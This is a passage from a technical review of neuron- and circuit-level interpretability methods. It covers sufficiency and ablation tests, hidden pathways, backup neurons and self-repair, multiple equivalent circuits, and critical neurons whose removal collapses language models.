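| Method | Retrained, CIFAR-10 | Retrained, Birdsnap | Lowest-ranked first, ImageNet |
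|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient (gradient score) | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient (integrated gradients) | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

Scoring neurons clearly worked better than scoring pixels directly, and smoothing the maps improved the results further (to 0.524 on CIFAR-10). Khakzar and colleagues take this to confirm that the selected neurons correspond to critical features of the input. But Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer and selects no path, does about as well. Retraining also produces a new network, so its accuracy is evidence about which pixels are informative rather than which neurons the original network used. Comparing the results with the gradient through randomly chosen active neurons would test the selection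 more directly.

### Sufficiency and the network's own route

The objection does not refute a claim of sufficiency, because x₁ and h do produce the answer in the three-neuron network when x₂ is ablated. But it is a mistake to conclude that the intact network produced the answer that way.

Selection can even create an ability that the network never had. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes masks that switch off some of the weights in a randomly initialised, untrained network. With a well-chosen mask, such a network classified images far better than chance. The masks acted on weights rather than neurons, and some came from a trained copy of the network, but a neuron search carries a similar risk. The more freely the search can choose neurons, the more its result may come from the selection rather than from the original network.

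Researchers have raised the same concern about language models. According to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a circuit can score well on faithfulness because it works well with the replacement activations, not because it is the mechanism the model normally uses. The problem is worst for a single prediction. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit and the full model may compute very different functions that happen to agree on one input.

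Reactivation can also distort a removal test. Ablating x₂ alone leaves the margin at 1 because h switches on, so x₂ looks unnecessary even though it supplied all the support for the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a similar effect in language models, where some late MLP neurons counteract an earlier attention head, and do so less when that head is ablated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) can find neurons like h, whose effect is hidden in the intact model. It measures the effect of ablating a unit in the intact model, measures it again after removing the main group, and subtracts the first effect from the second. Using effects on the margin, h scores 2 − 0 = 2, while a neuron that is irrelevant in both conditions scores about zero.

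The dead-neuron test is also biased, because it treats zero activation as the absence of a feature. This is reasonable for many ReLU detectors, but an answer can depend on a neuron staying inactive, as in the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues. If a neuron that usually lowers the margin is dead on this input, mean ablation would activate it and could flip the answer. Excluding dead neurons in advance would hide this dependence.

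### Language models, where activations are rarely zero

In most current language models, a neuron is almost never exactly zero. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU, the gated design that Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral use, in which a neuron with signals u and g has the activation

a = u · SiLU(g).

SiLU approaches zero for very negative g but reaches it only at g = 0. For example, with u = 3 and g = −5, the activation is about −0.1. A researcher could call every activation below some threshold dead, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and a small activation can still matter if the neuron's output vector is long.

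*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines a threshold by its effect on performance. Critical sparsity is the largest share of activations that one can set to zero without performance falling by more than 1%. This measure is useful for the model as a whole, but it doesn't establish that a particular neuron was idle on a particular prompt.

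A better substitute is to check whether a neuron's activation during the experiment also occurs in normal use. Grant and colleagues define a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. In their example, three ReLU units feed a score, and a score above zero means class A. Class-A inputs activate the first or second unit but never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B input raises the score from 0 to 0.5, and the entire increase comes from the third unit. They recommend comparing which ReLU units are on before and after an intervention.

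The test by Liu and Chen that holds later neurons within their normal ranges extends this to neurons that are never quite off. Each range covers 99.8% of a neuron's activations on natural prompts with the same answer, and the score is

(margin lost by holding the neurons in range) / (median size of the margin on natural prompts).

In the three-neuron network, h is always 0 in the intact run. Holding h at 0 after ablating x₂ lowers the margin from 1 to −1, so the score is 2.

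A stricter version restricts only the neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of the natural runs, which makes it the closest counterpart to the dead-neuron test. Liu and Chen compared the two versions on their planted pathways. They measured how likely each version was to rank a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The stricter version scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway consisted of new, normally silent units, but only 0.51 to 0.77 when it ran through existing neurons that are often active. The version that restricts every neuron still scored at least 0.82 on pathways through existing neurons. Checking only for dormant neurons would therefore miss many false pathways in a language model.

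Liu and Chen found a possible real case in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a search for a direction in the residual stream that would switch a verb between singular and plural, but excluded the most obvious directions. About 30% of the search's successes (49 of 154 in one setting) depended on later neurons being outside their usual ranges by more than a typical margin. The strict version flagged none of these successes, so the neurons involved were normally active ones pushed beyond their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may also react to the restriction itself.

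Training makes false routes more likely. On the "he" and "she" task, when the false route involved silent units or neurons pushed out of range, a search trained on the altered model relied mainly on that route in 81–100% of its successes. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, but slightly lowered the success rate. Learned gates are also trained to optimise the output directly, so a similar penalty might help them, though Liu and Chen did not test it on neuron selection.

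A simple way to check a selected set is to record each neuron's activation in the intact run, then repeat the keep test with the selected neurons held at those values. In the three-neuron network, {x₂} still gives a margin of 1, but {x₁, h} gives −1 because h stays at 0. The check doesn't require a definition of "dead", so it also works for SwiGLU neurons. But a later neuron held at its original value also retains information from neurons outside the set. A set that passes only when its activations are held fixed may be unable to compute the answer alone, so the ordinary keep test is still necessary.

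## Testing whether other neurons could do the same job

Two different sets of neurons can pass the keep test equally well, even when all the neurons in the first set are active on the input. If two sufficient sets are disjoint, like {A, C} and {B, D} in the four-neuron network, that is evidence that other neurons could do the same job. Disjoint flipping sets, such as {A, B} and {C, D}, instead suggest that the answer depends on several groups at once.

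### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz looked for disjoint flipping sets in three small language models, using 20 two-step questions. Each question has a bridge, the intermediate answer that leads to the final one. For the Lion King question, the bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar. For the question asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the bridge is France and the answer is Paris.

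The models answered nearly every separate step correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge (the answer to the first step), such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Yavuz kept the questions for which a model got both steps and the combined question right, with the correct final answer ahead of the bridge by a margin of at least 1.

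To choose 12 neurons for a question, Yavuz recorded activations on its first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz used gradients to estimate how much copying each neuron's activation into the combined question would lower the margin, then patched the top 300 neurons one at a time to measure their effects. The 12 were again the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by gradient estimate. Yavuz patched all 4,096 subsets of them.

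| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions studied | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips with all 12 neurons patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Replies that then begin with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flips with 12 random neurons patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped answers with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

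The answers rarely depended on the whole group. In eight of the 28 flipped cases, patching a single neuron was enough. The Lion King question required patching four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

The patch that causes these flips both removes what the neurons normally carry and supplies the bridge. It typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. To separate the two effects, Yavuz patched the same neurons with activations from a different two-step question, unrelated to Simba. The margin still fell by 85% to 92% of its starting value, about half the effect of the matching patch and typically just short of a flip. So the answer depends on something these neurons carry, but information about the bridge is often needed to complete the flip.

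The neurons' separate effects predicted the effects of subsets quite well (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), but on average a subset's effect was about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Backup would make it larger than the sum, because A and B have no effect separately and a large effect together. More likely, some neurons act through later ones in the same group, so adding their separate effects counts the same change twice.

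That doesn't show that backup is rare in these models. Yavuz chose the neurons by their individual effects and gradients, which are both zero for A and B, so a pair like that would never have entered the group. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs clearly departed from additivity, but numerical noise hid any interaction smaller than about 0.4 to 1.5 logits, depending on the model.

The groups also worked on rephrasings of their original question, where ranking the subsets by effect gave almost the same order (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). When Yavuz patched the same neurons on other questions, using activations from each question's own first step, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the original question.

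### Why the margin affects the number of alternatives

Disjoint flipping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped cases with a starting margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Simple arithmetic could explain much of this difference, so it doesn't establish that a confident answer depends on one particular group of neurons.

If the neurons' effects add up, two disjoint subsets that each flip the prediction must together lower the margin by more than twice its starting value. Ablating a full group of 12 neurons typically lowered it by only 1.5 to 1.9 times that value, so a group was unlikely to contain a second subset that could flip the prediction, regardless of what the rest of the model contained.

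The four-neuron network shows how misleading this can be. Suppose we raise its margin from 2.5 to 3.5 by changing only the constant in the formula. The minimal sufficient sets become {A}, {B} and {C, D}, so C and D can produce the answer without A or B. Yet A and B look indispensable if we consider only the minimal flipping sets, which become {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, because both sets contain them. A larger margin makes the answer harder to flip and gives the network more ways to reach it.

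Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results and describes the link with the margin as exploratory. The study is a single-author preprint that tested at most 11 questions per model, on models of no more than 1.7 billion parameters. The control was weak because it used only one random group per question, although none of the 32 groups flipped an answer.

Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their margins and did not check what the models wrote with each one patched. For the Lion King question, Yavuz did check four flipping subsets of four neurons in Qwen. Patching each one produced "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons.

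### Different circuits for the same task

In very small networks, researchers can list every circuit that does the job. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute logic gates such as XOR. They then tested every possible circuit, meaning a selection of neurons and connections, by running it with the rest of the network deleted. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly.

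Méloux and colleagues didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 are probably others with spare connections added. Finding a circuit also doesn't determine what the network is computing inside. They found an average of 536 ways to read the neurons of each circuit as a consistent series of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one small network.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number, though only up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

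It hasn't disappeared in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and they set every other connection to zero. They selected the connections with learned gates, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the connections in the first circuit, R:

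(1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the connections e in R,

where |E| is the number of connections in the model and σ(lₑ) rises towards 1 as the gate on e opens.

The two searches returned circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both circuits gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the researchers also found pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap.

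A drop in accuracy after deleting a circuit does not rule out another circuit that can do the same job. Deleting either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, so each looks necessary by the usual removal test. But the second circuit is perfectly accurate when it runs alone, and 1,193 of its 1,289 connections remain in the model after the first is deleted. Either both circuits need some of the 96 connections they share, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit once the first is gone.

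Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches, which returned circuits of about 930 connections on average. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, and they take this small overlap as evidence against a common core. This argument is not entirely convincing, because 20 random selections would almost certainly share no connections, and the 11 shared connections still achieved over 90% accuracy with everything else set to zero.

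Three of those connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues are right that no single connection is indispensable, but the model depends on at least two of the three.

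They also searched with all three connections forbidden, and no circuit they found exceeded 80% accuracy on the whole task. But when they split the sentences into two types by the order of the names, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each type without those connections. The three connections therefore looked indispensable only when one circuit had to handle both types.

Different circuits may work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which different templates for this task led to different circuits in three models, and points out that the earlier work did not test whether those circuits were functionally equivalent. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* suggests that equivalent components are likely to be found among those that feed an OR gate. On this task, the inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the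 same function, while the inputs to an AND gate typically came from components with different functions.

The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the model's output the circuit has to preserve. With another search method, circuits trained only to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6.4%. When Chen and colleagues required the circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%.

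They give a mathematical reason to expect many solutions when only the answer matters. If each part adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a circuit's output is the sum of those amounts, and many different selections have nearly the same sum. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten neurons from a hundred, while the margin is a single number. Selections with slightly different totals still give the same answer if the margin is large enough. The argument depends on the model being close to linear around the inputs in question, so it doesn't establish how many alternatives any particular prediction has.

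### Self-repair

A component can become important only after another is removed, as in the Hydra effect that McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this compensation by later components self-repair.

A well-studied example is how GPT-2 handles the Mary and John sentences. Three attention heads help it write the correct name, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three changes a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for the loss. Removing the three heads together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

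Scores from the intact model are poor at finding such backups. The paper measures success by the chance that a true backup ranks above another head, so guessing scores 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60, and the best gradient method scored 0.67. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after removing the main three scored 0.94. Removing other trios that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so damage alone doesn't explain the high score. In a further test of this ranking, the main three were removed while the backups it found were held at their original outputs. The margin then fell sharply, which is good evidence that changes in those backups had been supporting it.

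*Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers a different explanation of self-repair, in which no dormant component switches on. In the intact model, some later neurons oppose the answer in proportion to the signal they receive from an earlier neuron, so removing the earlier neuron also removes this opposition. For example, if a neuron adds 3 to the margin directly and causes a later one to subtract 1, ablating the first lowers the margin by only 2. The later neuron seems to repair the damage even though it doesn't do the earlier neuron's job.

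To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers changed the signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. They scaled the part of this signal that separates true statements from false ones by a factor λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference) to −1 (reversed). They then measured each later neuron's contribution to the margin, E, and fitted

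E(λ) = own + γλ.

A dormant backup would contribute nothing until the signal became weak enough, and then switch on. If a neuron instead opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, plotting the neuron's contribution against the signal gives a straight line with a negative slope γ. For example, with own = 1 and γ = −2, the neuron lowers the margin by 1 normally and raises it by 1 when the signal is gone.

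Of 81 later neurons and similar components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two new values fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). But the researchers had chosen components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion may be quite different among other components. Still, the results make it unsafe to call a neuron a backup just because its contribution rises after an ablation. It is better to check whether the neuron can support the answer in a keep test.

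### From 1,024 neurons to 18 in Pythia-1B

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested a small group of neurons in both directions. They studied how the language model Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They measured the average margin between the right and wrong verb forms, which is normally 3.48.

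The researchers ranked neurons with RelP. The top 1,024, together with the relevant attention heads, scored about 98% on both tests described below, so a much smaller group was bound to score lower. They then assembled 21 candidates, mostly from the top of the ranking, with a few added by hand. They dropped three of these one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal changed the scores least, which left 18.

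The final circuit also includes one attention head. Ten neurons detect plural subjects, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. The researchers define "necessity" as the share of the margin that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages, and "sufficiency" as how far the margin moves towards its opposite value when they copy in activations from the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural. Sufficiency here measures control over the verb, so it differs from a keep test.

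| Components changed | Margin with averages | Necessity | Margin with opposite values | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons and the head | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| The head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| The head and all MLP neurons in the scope | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

The scope, which is the set of layers and word positions where the researchers looked for neurons, contains about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit. Replacing all the neurons in the scope with averages lowers the margin only 0.18 more than replacing the circuit alone. This means the other neurons in the scope supply almost no net support once the circuit has been replaced, so a strong backup among them is unlikely.

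The head accounts for much of the effect, so we shouldn't attribute the full 78% to the 18 neurons. They raise necessity by 11 percentage points and sufficiency by 15, but even these increases don't measure the neurons' share, because the ten neurons before the head act largely through it. The average margin stays positive after the removal, so the circuit is not a flipping set for a typical sentence.

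Yao and colleagues also ran a test closer to a keep test. They left the circuit alone and gave every other neuron in the scope its value from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The margin was 3.54, almost unchanged. Parts of the model outside the scope still ran normally, including another attention head that carries some of the same information.

The circuit is not the smallest possible, and the researchers don't claim it is. Five of its eight final neurons work against the correct verb, and averaging all five raises the margin by about 25%. A search for the smallest sufficient set would discard them, but Yao and colleagues kept them to describe how the model works.

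Other neurons do more of the job when an adverb follows the phrase, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model still favors the right verb by 3.70, but the circuit's sufficiency drops to 42%. Earlier in training, after 2,000 steps, the model already chose the right verb almost every time, but two other heads carried most of the information. At that point, it took about 555 of the top-ranked neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both measures, compared with 31 at the end of training.

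### Looking for a second set

In a group as small as Yavuz's, researchers can test every subset to find which neurons appear in all the successful ones and whether any two successful subsets have no neurons in common. They should test each subset both by keeping only its neurons and by removing them, because a neuron can look replaceable in one test and irreplaceable in the other.

For larger pools, researchers have to sample subsets, which can find common alternatives but cannot rule out rare ones. If 300 random subsets of a given size produce no flip, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of subsets of that size would flip the answer. But 200 neurons have about 2.5 billion subsets of five, so a 1% limit still allows about 25 million that would flip it.

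The next step is to search again, excluding the neurons already found. For a sufficient set, the new search cannot keep any of those neurons. In the original four-neuron network, excluding A and C gives {B, D}. For a flipping set, the excluded neurons run normally while the search looks for another group to remove.

Forbidding the whole set reveals only alternatives that share no neurons with it, so it also helps to forbid one neuron at a time. Forbidding A alone leads to {B, C} or {B, D}, which shows that A is replaceable. If the search finds no sufficient set without a particular neuron, that neuron may be necessary in the stronger sense, though the search could have missed a substitute. An overlap penalty like the one Chen and colleagues used is more flexible because it allows a new set to reuse a neuron it needs.

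Finally, the researcher should report the margin before and after the intervention, for the selected group and for each alternative. An intervention that lowers the margin by 3 flips the answer if the margin starts at 2.5 but not if it starts at 3.5, even if the neurons do the same thing in both cases.

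## Testing whether the set is specific to the decision

If a model needs a set of neurons to produce any sensible output, the set explains nothing about a particular decision, even if it is minimal, active on the input and hard to replace. A search can also mistakenly select neurons that respond strongly to a class but that the network does not need to recognise that class.

### Neurons whose removal breaks the whole model

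Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. They tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

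Their search starts with a 30-token passage from Wikipedia. They add random noise to the numbers that represent each token at the model's input and record how much every neuron's activation changes. They average each neuron's changes over 100 noisy copies and rank the neurons from most to least sensitive. They then zero one more neuron at a time, starting with the most sensitive, until perplexity reaches ten times its normal value.

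In six of the 21 models, this took only three neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three raised perplexity on encyclopedia text from about 10 to about 22,000. In Gemma-7B, perplexity rose from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. (The paper's abstract attributes an increase of 20 orders of magnitude to the 72B model, but that figure is Gemma-7B's.) The largest set, in Qwen2.5-32B, had 45 neurons, and zeroing them raised perplexity only to about 100.

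When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is asked for the capital of France, it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with the first of its three critical neurons zeroed, 0.46 with two zeroed, and 0.000005 with all three zeroed. But zeroing all three also destroys the model's answers about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and what 2 + 2 is, because it then replies to every question with a string of slashes. If we tested only the question about France, we would miss that these neurons aren't specific to its answer.

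These neurons can pass a strict test of minimality. In two smaller models, Qin and colleagues zeroed every subset of the four critical neurons:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1.6 million | 387,000 |

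The results in the table are more consistent with the four neurons backing each other up than with the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe, in which each neuron depends on the others. If the neurons depended on one another, removing one would break the model, but any one of the four is enough to keep it working. A and B back each other up in the same way in the four-neuron network. Backup also explains why the collapse is so sudden.

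Most of the critical neurons are in the down-projection, the step that turns an MLP block's activations into its output. They therefore appear to be coordinates of the output vector rather than MLP neurons in the usual sense. Qin and colleagues also count over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, while its MLP blocks have only about 2.4 million hidden units, which suggests that they define neurons more broadly.

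A similar collapse does occur with ordinary MLP neurons. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They ranked neurons by the size of their activations on photographs from ten categories, such as dogs, sofas and trains. They then zeroed neurons in that order while the model described 100 new photographs from each category.

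Lu and colleagues found that zeroing the same five neurons made the model fail in all ten categories. They zeroed each neuron's gate signal, which in this gated design is the same as zeroing the neuron. Perplexity rose from between 2 and 3.3 to between 7,000 and 10,000, and the model also failed on questions without a picture. Three of the neurons are in layer 1 of the language model and two are in layer 30, out of 32 layers numbered from 0.

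A second model, InstructBLIP, needed at least 1,200 neurons, and 10,600 for photographs of trains. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust, but they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by the gradient. If InstructBLIP also has a few neurons with huge activations and small gradients, the second ranking could place them below a thousand others. Ranking InstructBLIP's neurons by activation size alone would settle this.

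### What these neurons may be doing

These neurons may produce or maintain massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues described these values in 2024 and found that they stay nearly constant across inputs. A constant value cannot carry information about Paris, but later layers may still rely on it.

They could rely on it through normalisation, which usually divides the stream by its root mean square. Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 640 and the others about 1 in size. The root mean square is about 10, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.1. If we set the large coordinate to zero, the root mean square falls to about 1, and the others enter the next block about ten times as large as usual.

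Reversing the sign of the large value would leave the root mean square unchanged, because squaring removes the sign. This would fit a result from Qin and colleagues, who multiplied the seven critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B by different factors. Perplexity rose from its normal 5.5 to 6.1 at a factor of 0.5, 2,194 at 0.3 and 3.9 million at zero, but only to 26 at −1, which reverses the neurons' signs at full strength. If the neurons mainly pushed the output in some direction, reversing their signs should raise perplexity more than zeroing them.

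Some evidence points the other way. In three large models, zeroing the 1,000 neurons with the largest activations raised perplexity only modestly, although Lu and colleagues used a similar ranking to find the five critical neurons in LLaVA. Qin and colleagues also report that masking did not change the normalisation values in any layer. This is surprising under any explanation, because such severe damage should change the size of the residual stream at least slightly. They may have recorded the normalisation layers' fixed weights instead.

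They also argue that the neurons are not outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors, but an activation can be very large at any precision. They suggest a link with attention sinks, where attention heads put much of their weight on the first token regardless of its content, but leave testing this to future work. A simpler experiment would be to replace each neuron's activation with its average. If the neurons supply only a constant, the model should keep working.

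### Neurons that respond to a class but are not needed for it

A neuron is selective for a class if it responds more strongly to that class than to others. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from image classifiers and found little relationship between a neuron's selectivity and the accuracy lost when it was removed, according to a review by Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*.

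Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a neuron whose removal wiped out one class completely would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at the class that each removal harmed most. They found a relationship between this harm and the neuron's selectivity, but Barrett and colleagues describe it as weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

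Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that selectivity predicts damage better when combined with average activity. They studied 50 classes in AlexNet and eight classes each in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, they divided every layer's neurons into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of these into four equal groups by average activity. They zeroed the resulting 16 groups one at a time and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

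Removing the group of neurons that was both most selective and most active did the most damage in all four networks. In one layer of AlexNet, removing it lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. The drop for "junco", a kind of bird, did not exceed 60 places in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, several other groups also mattered.

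Hayne and colleagues compared this damage with how well a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a group's activations, could identify the class. Probes did well on neurons selective for the class, but they also did well on neurons that respond to everything except the class, because those neurons are inactive when the class is present. Zeroing the second group did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class.

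Part of this contrast may come from replacing activations with zero. Doing so changes a very active neuron a lot, but it hardly tests whether the network depends on other neurons staying inactive. Repeating the experiment with each neuron's average over all classes as the replacement would show how much of the contrast remains. The main finding still holds for neurons that are selective but not very active, since the network can make its prediction without them even though they carry plenty of information about the class.

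### What knockoffs guarantee

NeuCEPT can make this error because it selects neurons by how informative they are about the prediction rather than by ablation. Vu and colleagues look for the Markov blanket, the smallest group of neurons in a layer that contains all of the layer's information about the prediction. They estimate it with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the number of irrelevant neurons selected.

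For each neuron, the method generates a knockoff, an artificial activation with the same correlations to the other neurons but no information about the prediction beyond what the real activations already contain. It then scores how useful the neuron and its knockoff are for predicting the answer. If the scores are U and Ũ, the difference is

W = U − Ũ.

A neuron outside the blanket is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of neurons with W ≤ −t is therefore a fair estimate of how many irrelevant neurons have W ≥ t. The method finds the smallest t for which

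(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every neuron with W ≥ t. (The paper prints the first condition as W ≤ t, without the minus sign.) On average, at most a share q of the selected neurons then lie outside the blanket, so the precision is at least 1 − q.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method has to select at least 1/q neurons or none at all, even if no neuron has a very negative W. Vu and colleagues set the precision between 90% and 98% for LeNet, a small image classifier. At 98%, the method has to return at least 50 neurons or none, so it could never find a critical set of 18.

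The guarantee also limits only false inclusions, so the method can meet it while missing most of the blanket. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Vu and colleagues set the precision between 40% and 80%, so at the lowest setting up to 60% of the selected neurons could be irrelevant. The proof assumes that we know the joint distribution of all the activations, but they had to estimate it from samples. They also ran the selection 50 times for stability and often kept only the top 10, 30 or 100 neurons. A guarantee for one complete list does not automatically cover the top of a list built from many runs.

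Even a perfect selection would show only that the neurons carry information, so neuron E, the copy of C that the network never uses, could still pass.

### Planting a mechanism

To test NeuCEPT, Vu and colleagues trained networks in ways that gave them some idea of how the networks reached their answers. They first trained LeNet to identify the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, then gave it a new output layer and trained it to classify digits only as even or odd. They expected this network to reach "even" through at least five mechanisms, one for each even digit. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch to classify digits as even or odd.

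They did the same with VGG11 on CIFAR-10, training the network first to recognize the ten classes and then only to tell animals from objects. This time they froze the layers up to the sixth convolutional layer so that the second round of training could not erase what those layers had learned.

They then grouped all the images that belonged to one answer, such as "even", by the activations of the selected neurons, without using the digit labels. Finally, they measured how much uncertainty about the digit remained once they knew an image's group. With five equally common digits, this uncertainty is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits if the groups are unrelated to the digits and 0 if each group contains only one digit.

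For LeNet, the uncertainty was lowest with five groups, which matches the five planted mechanisms. It was also consistently lower in the network that had first learned the digits than in the comparison network. When Vu and colleagues chose the neurons with other methods, such as integrated gradients, the difference between the two networks was close to zero in some layers. On CIFAR-10, NeuCEPT again distinguished the two networks, but no number of groups stood out as clearly. Vu and colleagues report these uncertainties but not how often the method recovers a planted mechanism.

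It is also a weaker test of causes than it first appears. Learning the digits first ensures that the network has digit information at the start of the second round of training, but not that the final network uses that information to answer "even". LeNet could have kept its digit detectors while learning a more direct way to compute the answer, and the selected neurons would still separate the digits.

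Vu and colleagues tested the neurons' influence by adding random noise to a layer, with less noise on the selected neurons than on the others. This is similar to a keep test, but milder. Accuracy usually fell less when NeuCEPT selected the neurons than when the other methods did. The result is evidence that the selected neurons help the network classify images, but it doesn't show that the network distinguishes the individual digits while computing its answer.

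The selected neurons can be useful for some purposes even if they only carry information about a prediction and play no part in producing it. Vu and colleagues applied NeuCEPT to CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. On their sample, 60.6% of its positive predictions were correct. When they grouped these predictions by their selected neurons, 36.7% were correct in one group of 150 and 91.3% in another group of 180. A doctor could use these groups to decide which predictions to distrust.

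### Six checks for specificity

A claim that particular neurons explain a decision needs checks against both errors. Each check below rules out a different false conclusion.

1. Ablate random neurons from the same layers with similar activation sizes. If they change the answer too, it is wrong to conclude that the selected neurons are special, because any disturbance of that size would do. Ideally, both ablations also move the residual stream equally far. Qin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues chose their random neurons without such matching, and a random draw mostly returns neurons with modest activations. If a model has no other neurons large enough to serve as controls, that is itself a warning. It also helps to draw many groups. If the selected group does more damage than each of 99 matched random groups, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.

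2. Replace the activations with values from other inputs that have different answers. If the answer survives, it is wrong to conclude that the neurons carry information about this answer. They may supply only a constant signal, as Yavuz's twelve neurons did on the questions about capital cities.

3. Rephrase the input in ways that played no part in the selection. If the effect disappears, the neurons belong to one wording, or the search merely found a coincidence. Passing this check says nothing about specificity by itself, because neurons that break the whole model will break it on every rephrasing.

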